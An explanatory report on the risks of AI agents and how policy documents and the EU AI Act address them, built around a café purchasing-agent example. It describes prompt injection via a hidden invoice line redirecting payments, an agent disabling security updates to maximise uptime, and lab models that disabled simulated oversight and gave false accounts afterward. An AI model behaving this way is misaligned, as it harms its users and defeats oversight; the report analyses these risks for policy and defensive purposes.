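# What AI policy documents say about the risks of AI agents

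## What is an AI agent, and what can go wrong when it acts?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal using tools or other software, with limited human direction at each step. It may send messages, run code, fill in forms or spend money. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, 24 of which came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. The European Union adopted its AI Act in the same period, and many governments had by then published AI strategies and guidance. Lawmakers and officials therefore wrote much of today's AI policy before such agents reached the market or just as they did.

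### From model to agent

An AI model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is a model together with the interface, tools and settings that make it usable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

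An agent also needs a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes the result, and starts again. Software around the model, which the study calls the harness, keeps the loop running by converting the model's text into actions, such as a request to a website, and feeding the results back as input. It can also pause the loop until a person approves the next step. Other software gives the model its tools (a browser, an email account, a payment service) and a memory that lasts from one step to the next. The agent also needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that other software uses to identify it and grant it access.

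*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) puts the same structure into two equations, which in plainer notation read:

$$\text{action}_t = f_\theta(\text{observation}_t,\ \text{memory}_t)$$

$$\text{memory}_{t+1} = g(\text{memory}_t,\ \text{observation}_t,\ \text{action}_t)$$

At step *t* the agent receives an observation (an email, a web page, an error message) and combines it with its memory to produce an action. The function *g* then updates the memory, so anything the agent reads today can be stored and change what it does next week. The trained model appears only as θ. Whoever assembles and connects the agent determines what it can observe, what it stores and what its actions can reach.

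Researchers define "AI agent" differently, and the term's legal definition is still disputed. IAPS's *AI Agent Governance*, a think tank's field guide, emphasizes that agents get little or no explicit instruction about how to reach a goal. Staufer and colleagues set a more concrete test for their index. A system had to work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, and handle under-specified instructions across a range of tasks.

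### A purchasing agent

Suppose a software firm of ten people sells a purchasing agent to other businesses. The firm pays a large developer for access to a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, instead of training its own. It writes the harness, the standing instructions and the connections to suppliers' websites. One customer, a chain of cafés, links the agent to its email and a payment account, and gives it the goal of keeping the kitchens stocked while spending as little as possible.

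The EU AI Act has terms for these parties. A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market or into service, so the large developer is the provider of the model and the small firm is the provider of the agent. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, so the café chain is the deployer. The suppliers who receive the agent's orders are neither providers nor deployers. This arrangement is common. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of their 30 agents relied on three families of model, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

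If the same model runs as a chatbot, a café manager might ask it which wholesaler has the cheapest oat milk and get an answer, possibly with an invented price. Nothing happens until the manager acts on that answer. Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot's errors mostly cause harm through a person who acts on them, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* attributes this difference to an agent's power to change the state of other systems, because its errors then pass into records, workflows and later decisions.

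Agents can already carry out long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, which is about the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure reliably. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), 40% of respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion said that their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. These figures are self-reported. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 still mostly kept agents to internal work that staff could check or, where outsiders were involved, to narrow tasks with strict limits, so the cafés' agent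 has more freedom than most.

### The risks that come from acting

Six risks recur in technical and official writing on agents: mistaken actions, actions beyond the agent's authority, prompt injection, pursuit of a goal its users did not intend, failures among interacting agents, and unclear responsibility. Most have some counterpart in chatbots or older software. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the research, treats agents mainly as amplifying existing risks. Its example is harmful persuasion, which stays within the conversation in a chat but can carry over into a series of actions in an agent.

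The simplest risk is that an agent acts by mistake. If the purchasing agent misreads a price list, it can order four hundred cartons of milk, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues report that many kinds of error, including invented facts, have become less likely, but that systems still often make mistakes on complex tasks and that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent makes them. Errors also accumulate over a long task. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step order without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Some mistakes are possible only when an agent has tools. Bengio and colleagues list a case in which an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) gives the example of an agent with deletion rights that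 reads too much into an instruction.

An agent that orders too much milk is still doing the kind of task the café chain gave it. An agent can also do things that nobody with authority wanted, because its software permissions are usually wider than its job requires. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent that installs security patches and can write to the whole file system. A malicious insider outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. In another scenario, closer to the café example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the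 agent's workflow gains all of that access, alters contracts and approves payments, and the audit log records these as the trusted agent's actions.

Security engineers call this pattern the "confused deputy", and both the pattern and its remedies long predate language models. Reid and colleagues compare the remedies to ordinary office practice, in which each role gets the minimum access it needs and the person who requests a payment cannot also approve it. Language models make the access easier to misuse, because a politely worded sentence may be enough.

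Prompt injection can work even if the attacker has never dealt with the agent's owner. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, which lead it to act against its user's wishes. A language model receives its user's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text, and no known method separates the two with complete reliability. For example, a fraudster could send the cafés an invoice with a line in white letters on a white background, directing all future payments to a new account. Bengio and colleagues consider such attacks particularly hard to defend against because they arrive through content that neither the user nor the developer controls. Language models have the same weakness in a chat window, where a pasted document can distort an answer, but an attacker can use it to steal when the model has access to a payment account.

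An agent can pursue the wrong goal without any attacker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart. The cafés' agent, told to spend as little as possible, might buy stock close to its expiry date. These are failures of specification, in which the stated goal is a poor substitute for the intended one. Training can also go wrong when the goal is sound. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved it, the agent went to the old spot and ignored the coin.

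The most extreme form of this risk is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised this concern long before anyone could build such a system, and experts still disagree on whether it is plausible. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the necessary abilities. In laboratory tests, however, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they had done. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed that agents under evaluation broke into real organisations' systems. These incidents do not meet the definition of loss of control above, but they make the laboratory results harder to dismiss. Bengio and colleagues note that the potential harm depends not only on the model but also on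 the systems an agent can access, its channels to the outside world and its permissions to act. A model limited to a chat window has little of any of these.

If a dairy wholesaler also uses an agent, to set prices and accept orders, the two agents may drive each other into a series of trades that neither company wanted, even if each works as designed. This is multi-agent risk, which arises when several agents interact, even if each behaves acceptably alone. Reid and colleagues argue that such failures can't be reduced to the faults of individual agents, so testing each agent separately will miss them, and that they can spread faster than a person can react. When the agents belong to different companies, neither company's controls cover the whole system. Copies of one agent also share its flaws, whereas human workers don't all have the same ones, and reliance on three model families could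 spread shared flaws across competing products.

Of the risks listed, failures caused by interactions between agents are the most plausibly new, but they also have the least evidence behind them. Bengio and colleagues found little empirical work on such failures in deployed systems and were unsure how far older research on interacting software applies. Reid and colleagues encountered few organisations that deliberately connect agents to one another.

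Unclear responsibility leaves no one to correct the other failures or pay for them. If the cafés lose money to a false invoice, the fault might lie with the model, the small firm's harness, the chain's decision to connect its payment account, or all three. Disputes over who in a supply chain is responsible for a defect are old, but agents add new difficulties. Reid and colleagues note that investigators may have to reconstruct a chain of actions after the event, and that the threat of dismissal or liability does not deter an agent as it does an employee. Outsiders also have little information. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 240 safety-related points across their 30 agents and found none for 135 of those points. Most of the agents do not identify themselves as AI to third parties by default, so the wholesaler might not know it was dealing with one.

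### Which documents bind

A governance document is any law, bill, regulation, standard, official guidance, strategy or declaration that addresses AI. The kinds differ greatly in legal force.

| Kind | Who issues it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Yes, for those it covers, once it takes effect |
| Bill | A government or a member of the legislature, as a proposal | No, unless the legislature passes it |
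| Regulation | Usually a ministry or agency, under powers that a statute grants | Yes |
| Standard | A standards body, often with industry | Not by itself; a law or a contract can require it |
| Guidance | A regulator or other public body | Usually not, though a court may weigh it as evidence of good practice |
| Declaration | Several governments together | Usually a political commitment only |

National strategies set out a government's plans and generally impose no duties on private firms. In EU law, a "regulation" is an act that applies directly in every member state. The AI Act is a regulation in this sense, and it functions as a statute.

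A document can look official without being legally binding. The US Federal Register, the government's daily journal, publishes binding rules, but in January 2026 it also published a request for information in which NIST (2026), the US standards institute, asked the public how to secure AI agents. The request obliges nobody to do anything, and NIST's announcement of it (2026) presents the guidelines that may follow as voluntary. The guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners is much firmer in tone. It recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which on a strict reading rules out giving one a payment account, but the café chain would not break any law just by ignoring that advice.

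Some documents fall between binding law and voluntary guidance. Bengio and colleagues describe the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as non-binding, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets its binding duties under the AI Act. A count of the documents that mention agents therefore combines texts with very different legal force.

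## How often do AI policy documents mention agent risks?

US federal AI documents rarely mention harmful interactions between agents, the risk most specific to agents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 such documents and found that nine mention this risk, one of which sets out detailed measures. The paper found that 332 mention security weaknesses in AI systems, a category broad enough to include many attacks on agents.

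These figures are less precise than they look, because they depend on which documents the archive holds and how a language model sorted them into 24 risk categories. None of those categories is about an agent acting alone.

### The archive and the classifier

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), which collects laws, bills, regulations, standards and similar texts that directly and substantively address AI. According to Hung and colleagues, it holds most of the federal AI laws and regulations enacted or proposed since 2020, and most executive orders. It usually leaves out general laws that affect AI but aren't about it.

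In October 2025, a team from CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that catalogues AI risks, published a pilot study of the archive. The study, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), classified more than 950 documents by the risks they address, the industries they concern and several other features. By April 2026, the team had extended the work to more than 1,000 documents (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

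The team used an existing list of 24 risk categories, which range from toxic content to environmental harm. Researchers at MIT had compiled it from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues explain in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of experts that uses the same list. Four of the categories bear most directly on agents:

- "Multi-agent risks" covers conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses that arise when agents interact.
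- "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" covers failures of specification and training, such as the agent that disables security updates to maximise uptime.
- "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people who hand key decisions to AI systems and AI systems that reduce human control. "Agency" here belongs to the people, so a document can fall into this category without having anything to do with AI agents.
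- "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" covers exploitable flaws in AI systems, development tools and hardware. Prompt injection belongs here, but so does a flaw in a chip.

The researchers score each document from 1 to 3 in each category. A score of 1 means that the document does not mention the risk. A score of 2 means that it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, with no specific measures. A score of 3, which they call good coverage, requires explicit measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more. For example, a bill that told a government agency to study how purchasing agents might drive up each other's prices would score 2 for multi-agent risk. A bill that required the agents' operators to cap orders, log every exchange between agents and stop trading when prices moved too far would score 3.

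The document also has to address the risk itself. Hung and colleagues don't count a description of ordinary oversight arrangements as coverage of "governance failure" unless the text says how those arrangements might fail. This standard keeps vague language from inflating the counts, but it can also exclude useful rules. For example, a law that required a person to approve every payment above $500 would limit the damage a faulty purchasing agent could do, but under this standard it should get no credit unless it described that danger.

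Classifying a thousand documents against 24 categories by hand is slow, so the team used a language model. CSET reports that they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. According to Hung and colleagues, the six documents came from several US jurisdictions, and the comparison considered cost as well as agreement among the reviewers.

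In the pilot, multi-agent risk was among the three least covered categories, along with AI welfare and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's analysis of about 1,000 documents, it again ranked near the bottom for coverage. The most covered categories in that analysis were system security, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, privacy, and lack of transparency. The Initiative suggests that a risk may get more coverage when it fits a concept regulators already use, such as privacy or product safety.

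### Breadth and depth in 684 federal documents

Rankings don't show how large the differences are, and for that the federal study is more useful. Hung and colleagues took from AGORA the documents that federal bodies had proposed or adopted and whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They then measured each risk in two ways:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{\text{documents that mention the risk}}{684}$$

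$$\text{depth} = \frac{\text{documents with good coverage of the risk}}{\text{documents that mention the risk}}$$

Of the 684 documents, 332 mention system security risk, a breadth of 48.5%. Of those 332, 73 have good coverage of it, a depth of 22.0%. Nine documents mention multi-agent risk, a breadth of 1.3%, and one of the nine has good coverage, a depth of 11.1%. Multiplying breadth by depth gives the share of all documents with good coverage, which is 10.7% for system security and about 0.15% for multi-agent risk.

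The table shows the same calculation for the four categories above and two others that agents can fall under. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers systems that fail to perform reliably, and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, cyber-offence and self-proliferation.

| Risk category | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
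|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 25.0% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |

Breadth varies far more than depth. Far fewer documents mention AI pursuing its own goals than mention system security, but those that do are slightly more likely to set out measures. Thin treatment is the norm for every kind of AI risk in the corpus. The highest depth for any category is 44.7%, for exposure to toxic content.

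Only nine documents mention multi-agent risk. That count is safer to rely on than the depth figure, which is too unstable to interpret. If the classifier had given one more of the nine a score of 3, depth would have doubled to 22%, the same as for system security. Hung and colleagues warn against reading much into the depth of categories that few documents mention.

The other rows overstate the attention that agents receive. Lack of capability or robustness includes a purchasing agent that orders four hundred cartons of milk by mistake, but also a medical scanner that misreads an image. An agent that acts beyond its authority might fall under system security, along with stolen training data. The 332 documents on security are therefore the most that could deal with attacks on agents, and the true number could be far lower. It cannot be determined from the study because the taxonomy does not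 separate agents from other AI systems.

Hung and colleagues attribute the thin coverage of multi-agent risk to the subject being new and highly technical, and to the undeveloped law on agents' contracts and on liability for the harm agents cause. Timing probably matters too. The corpus goes back to 2020, so many of the documents predate most of today's agents. Legislation is also slow. Several of the enacted texts took more than a year to pass, and one took 664 days. Hung and colleagues do not break the risk counts down by year, so it is unclear whether mentions of multi-agent risk have started to rise.

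The documents also concentrate on government. National security appears in 415 of them and public administration in 392. Finance and insurance appears in 93, and the sector that includes cafés (accommodation, food and other services) in 33, two of which cover it well. A café chain would find very few rules in these documents about its own use of AI, whether or not it used an agent.

### How experts rated the same risks

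A risk that few documents mention may deserve little attention. To test this, Hung and colleagues compared their counts with the survey by Saeri and colleagues, who asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 risks. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Apart from a question about their top concerns, the experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 109 people rated multi-agent risks and 125 rated AI pursuing its own goals.

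Each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online companion to the survey, explains how these became a single score. If an expert gives 20% to negligible harm (level 1), 30% to minor (2), 30% to substantial (3), 15% to severe (4) and 5% to catastrophic (5), the expected severity is

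$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.30 \times 2 + 0.30 \times 3 + 0.15 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 5 = 2.55.$$

Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. The experts answered once assuming that governments and companies add no further AI safeguards, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective steps. Without further safeguards, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. For AI pursuing its own goals, the chance was 9% with pragmatic steps, 8 percentage points lower than without them. Even with those steps, every risk, including multi-agent risk, stayed at 5% or above.

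The experts rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information as the five most severe categories. None of the four categories closest to agents was among them, or among the top five when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. The survey therefore supports the claim that specialists consider multi-agent risk serious while federal documents hardly mention it, but not the stronger claim that it is the most serious risk policymakers have neglected. Hung and colleagues also report that the experts agreed several sectors are highly vulnerable to multi-agent risk.

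In their written comments, the experts disagreed about what kind of risk multi-agent systems pose. One feared that people would depend on millions of interacting agents and then be unable to switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. Another called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own", and thought that transparency and proper controls on deployed systems would deal with much of the problem. If the second expert is right, a document on security or transparency may give some protection against multi-agent failures without mentioning them, and a count of nine exaggerates the gap.

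The panel assigned the highest responsibility for most risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It assigned low to moderate responsibility to users and affected members of the public, although it judged them the most vulnerable. In the purchasing agent example, the large developer and the state would bear most of the responsibility, and the café chain less. The panel agreed less about the groups in between, such as whether companies that supply computing power and data should be responsible for multi-agent risks. Saeri and colleagues consider this a dispute about values that more data would not settle.

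The survey's probabilities are more useful for comparing risks than as forecasts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. The survey also counts a $100 billion loss and a million deaths equally as catastrophes, although they are very different events.

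Hung and colleagues used the survey's separate ratings of how vulnerable each industry is, on a scale from 1 to 5, to calculate a gap between vulnerability and attention. For each pair of a risk and a sector, they put the rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtract the sector's share of the documents on that risk:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{rating} - 1}{4} - \frac{\text{documents that mention both the risk and the sector}}{\text{documents that mention the risk}}$$

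Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, and that rating of 5 converts to a score of (5 − 1)/4 = 1. Only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is 0.80. The study combines each sector's 24 gaps by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. Finance has the largest combined gap of any sector. In a second version of the score that also accounts for depth, finance and health care have the largest gaps.

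The result is relevant to agents with payment accounts, but it is weak evidence about them. The method makes most gaps positive, because few documents would ever mention every vulnerable sector, and Hung and colleagues present the scores only as a relative ranking. Nine documents cover multi-agent risk, so a single document shifts a sector's share by 11 percentage points. The study's appendix also swaps the definitions of fraud and cyberattacks, so the 20% figure may belong to the wrong risk.

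### A smaller scoring of 21 instruments

Franklin (2026) used a different method and found a similar overall picture. The forum post, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 prominent instruments against 29 risks. The instruments included the EU AI Act, NIST's risk management framework, the Bletchley Declaration and the safety policies of several AI companies. Each instrument scored 0 for a risk it did not address, 1 for a risk it only mentioned, 2 if it contained specific provisions, and 3 if enforcement backed those provisions.

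The average across all 609 combinations was 0.64 out of 3. When Franklin grouped the 29 risks into eight domains, 58% of the combinations scored 0 and another 30% scored 1. Alignment and control, the domain closest to agent risks, had the highest average at 1.04, barely above the score for a mention. The risks with almost no coverage anywhere included protocols for autonomous escalation and monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while pursuing other aims.

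Company policies scored higher than law on the more technical risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each scored 2.3 on alignment and control and 2.3 on security and conflict. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework scored 2.0 on security and conflict. The EU AI Act scored 1.3 on alignment and control and 0.5 on security and conflict. The company policies scored far lower on economic risks than on these technical risks. Anthropic's policy scored 0.3 on economic risks and Google DeepMind's scored 0.0, while the average across all 21 instruments was 0.30.

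These scores depend heavily on how detailed the text is. A thorough voluntary policy can earn a 2 on many risks, including some where a law backed by fines earns a 0 because it leaves them out. The scores do not mean that company policies protect people better than the AI Act does. A company writes its own policy and can change it, and no company policy earned a 3 on any risk, because none has outside enforcement.

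Franklin's scale has stricter requirements for high scores than the MIT scale. Detailed guidance that nobody enforces can count as good coverage on the MIT scale but can score at most 2 on Franklin's, so the two averages are not comparable. The samples also serve different purposes. Franklin chose the instruments for their prominence, geographic spread and relevance to the most advanced AI, while AGORA is meant to include almost everything within its scope.

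One person assigned all the scores, but Franklin published the excerpts and reasoning behind each one, so readers can challenge them. Franklin also found that autonomous agents did not fit any of the 29 risks, and concluded that no existing instrument deals with them coherently. That conclusion doesn't follow from a matrix with no row for agents and a sample of 21. NIST's request for information on securing agents is not a rule, but it is a federal document devoted to the subject.

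### How far the counts can be trusted

The MIT and CSET results have been checked more than Franklin's, but still not much. The trial's six documents are too few to test a classifier on a rare category. Six documents drawn at random from the federal corpus would have only about an 8% chance of including any that mention multi-agent risk. The trial may have shown that the model can recognise common subjects such as privacy, but it can hardly have shown how well the model recognises multi-agent risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that a systematic validation is still under way and that it uses spot checks to find mistakes in the meantime. Hung and colleagues list reliance on a language model as a limitation of their study and give no error rate for any category.

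Most of the known errors are overcounts. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the classifier tends to count a document as covering a risk when the text only contains language about governance. An older version of the initiative's dashboard, the *AI Governance Map*, carried a warning that the model had applied the wrong meaning of "governance failure" and that the category's high ranking was unreliable. The federal study still puts governance failure among the four most mentioned risks. Its instructions now explicitly address the confusion, but the study reports no test of whether they fixed it.

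False mentions would make the true number of documents on multi-agent risk lower than nine. If the classifier wrongly found the risk in just 1% of the documents that do not mention it, it would produce about seven false mentions. Missed documents would make the true number higher, but nobody has published an estimate of how many the classifier misses. The true number could plausibly be three or twenty. Either is far below the 332 documents counted for system security, so multi-agent risk is probably still mentioned much less often.

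The pilot, the larger mapping and the federal study share an archive, a taxonomy and a classifier, so they do not independently confirm one another. A flaw in any of these shared parts would affect all three studies. Several of the same researchers also ran the expert survey. Franklin's scoring is separate, but it does not cover multi-agent risk specifically.

The archive also limits the conclusions. Most of AGORA's documents are American and in English, so a low count is weak evidence of how often policy documents in Europe, Singapore or China mention agent risks. The federal study ends on 20 January 2026, so it misses nearly all of 2026, when official writing on agents grew. Many of the texts are bills that Congress may never pass. CSET counted 147 AI-related laws in AGORA that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, compared with 684 documents in the federal study, although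 that study also includes executive orders and agency documents.

Breadth counts every document equally. One of the 684 documents is a section of a flood-forecasting law that sets up a hydrology research fellowship and names AI as a possible research topic. It has little reason to discuss agents that collude on prices, yet it lowers the breadth of multi-agent risk as much as a major executive order that ignores the subject. A breadth of 1.3% therefore does not by itself show that the risk is neglected. Comparing it with other risks in the same corpus is more informative, although multi-agent risk is a much narrower category than system security.

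The major frameworks refer to agents or autonomous systems even where they do not discuss multi-agent risk. Both the EU AI Act and NIST's risk management framework, for example, say in their definitions of an AI system that some systems act more independently than others. Such a definition brings agents within a framework's scope but does not supply rules for an agent that sends money or signs contracts. The content analyses looked for rules and for discussion of specific risks.

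AGORA's largest omission is general law. It leaves out most statutes that do not mention AI and almost all of the law of contract, negligence and fraud. Hung and colleagues point out that finance and health care, the two sectors with the largest gaps, already have extensive regulation that AGORA does not capture. They describe their findings as a guide to where further investigation is needed, and do not claim that any sector lacks adequate rules.

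The coverage these studies measure does not show whether the café chain has legal protection. A bill with a careful chapter on interacting agents would count as good coverage even if Congress never voted on it, but the chain could not rely on an unpassed bill in court. If the wholesaler's agent charged ten times the agreed price, the chain would turn to the contract and to ordinary commercial law, which these studies do not count.

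## How does the EU AI Act apply to agents?

The EU AI Act applies to AI agents but has no rules written specifically for them. An agent counts as an AI system, and the model inside it usually counts as a general-purpose AI model, so one product can create duties for two companies. The duties for the agent itself depend mostly on what its provider sells it for. The strictest duties, which start in December 2027, cover uses such as recruitment and credit assessment and would probably never apply to an agent that buys milk for cafés.

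### Agents as AI systems

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that agents satisfy every element of this definition. The purchasing agent has some autonomy even if a manager approves each order. It adapts when it stores what it has read, and it influences a virtual environment when it places an order on a wholesaler's website. Nannini and colleagues think lawmakers deliberately left "agent" without a legal definition because they wanted a definition of AI systems that would not need updating whenever system designs changed.

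The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page on its service desk for the Act, says the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are sufficient to cover agents, so the rules for both apply even though agents are not a separate category. The Commission says an agent "typically" contains a general-purpose model, but that it cannot be more precise because people use the word "agent" for different kinds of software. It calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary". The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI, has so far issued a call for tenders that includes work on testing agents' safety and security.

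Some rules apply to an agent whatever its use. Article 5 bans certain practices, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. The Commission notes that providers may need to design safeguards into an agent to prevent these practices. Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The small firm must design the cafés' agent to disclose that it is an AI system when it emails a sales clerk at the dairy wholesaler. This duty covers only interactions with people, so it does not apply if the wholesaler's own agent reads the email instead.

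The café chain is legally the deployer even though it never touches the code. Under the Commission's guidelines on Article 50, published in the EU's Official Journal in November 2026, the deployer is whoever is responsible for deciding to use a system and for how it is used. *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, points out that a deployer does not need technical control.

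### When an agent is high-risk

Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. An agent can become one in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs a third-party safety check under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device. The other way is for its provider to intend it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including recruitment, education, credit assessment and the administration of justice.

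Nannini and colleagues sorted common agents into nine categories by what they do. An agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is high-risk, but one that checks invoices against purchase orders and triggers payments is not, unless it also assesses creditworthiness. The cafés' agent resembles the invoice agent, so it is not high-risk either. High-risk status therefore depends much more on whose rights or safety a decision affects than on what the agent has the power to do, and an agent that controls a company's money may come with fewer legal duties than one that ranks job candidates.

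Whether an AI system falls under one of the Act's listed high-risk uses depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This test is easy to apply to a CV scanner but hard to apply to a general assistant, which can screen CVs even if nobody sold it for that. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid high-risk status simply by describing an agent's purpose narrowly.

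The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close much of that gap. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes it high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes the excluded use. Many general-purpose agents would therefore be high-risk unless their providers clearly restricted them. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, lists "complex or agentic systems" among the topics that the draft clarifies and gives 23 June 2026 as the end of the consultation.

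A customer can also change what an agent is for. Suppose a café manager forwards forty job applications to the purchasing agent and asks it to choose five people to interview. The agent has access to the inbox and runs on a general-purpose model, so it will probably comply. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The café chain could then have the same duties as a maker of recruitment software. It is unclear whether one instruction counts as such a change, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

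The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation that amended the Act, requires the original provider to help in this situation. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the provider clearly ruled out adapting its system for high-risk use. One sentence in the small firm's contract could therefore leave the café chain with duties it cannot carry out and no right to the firm's help.

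### What a high-risk agent has to satisfy

The table shows four of the main requirements, with a recruitment agent as the example.

| Article | Requirement | What it could mean for a recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The provider manages risks throughout the system's life | The firm looks for ways in which the agent could treat applicants unfairly, reduces them, and repeats this after updates |
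| 12 | The system records events automatically | A log shows which CVs the agent opened, which tools it used and whom it rejected |
| 14 | People can oversee the system and interrupt it | A recruiter can understand a rejection, overrule it and halt the agent |
| 15 | The system is suitably accurate, robust and secure | The firm declares the agent's accuracy, plans for tool failures and protects it against CVs with hidden instructions |

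These requirements are broad, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards that turn them into specifications. A provider that follows the finished standards will be legally presumed to comply. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is in operation when they identify the characteristics that affect its risks. A firm would have to treat an agent that sends rejections itself differently from one that only suggests them. None of the drafts treats agents as a separate category.

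This is weak evidence of what the final standard will require, because Nannini and colleagues worked from drafts of January 2026, most of them confidential and open to revision, and describe their general scope without citing clauses. On cybersecurity, they reason from Article 15 of the Act itself, which requires protection against attack. They conclude that a standard for agents that use tools would have to address where the limits on an agent's access are enforced, and they favour enforcing them outside the model. If a prompt injection makes the model ignore an instruction not to spend more than €500, for example, a payment service with the same limit can still refuse the payment.

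Their most far-reaching conclusion is that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently satisfy the Act. Under EU product law, a provider has to establish through an assessment that a high-risk system complies before selling it. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not plan for in that assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment, but adaptation that the provider anticipated and assessed in advance does not.

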